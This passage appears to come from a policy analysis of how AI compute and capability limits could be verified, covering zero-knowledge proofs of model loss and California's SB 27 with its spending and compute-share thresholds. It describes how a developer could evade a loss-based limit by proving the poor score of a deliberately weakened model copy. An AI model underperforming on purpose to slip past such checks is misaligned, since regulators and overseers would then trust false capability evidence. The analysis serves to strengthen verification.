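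zkLLMPoT shows that proving a model's loss takes far less computation than proving how it was trained. But a legal limit based on loss has the same weakness as a proof of work. A good score is evidence that a model has at least a certain ability, but a developer trying not to cross the limit benefits from a bad score. It could commit to a weakened copy of its model and truthfully prove that the copy scores badly. The verifier would also need evidence that the developer had no better version, which again means accounting for its chips.

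SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, avoids measuring each new run. It would apply to developers that have spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). A company with that budget is unlikely to have stayed below 10^25 FLOP, so few cases should depend on an exact count. But the bill would also cap the share of compute that these companies can use for this research and development, and inspectors would have to verify that share. A company that reported a share just under the cap would be hard to certify for the same reason as a run just under a threshold.
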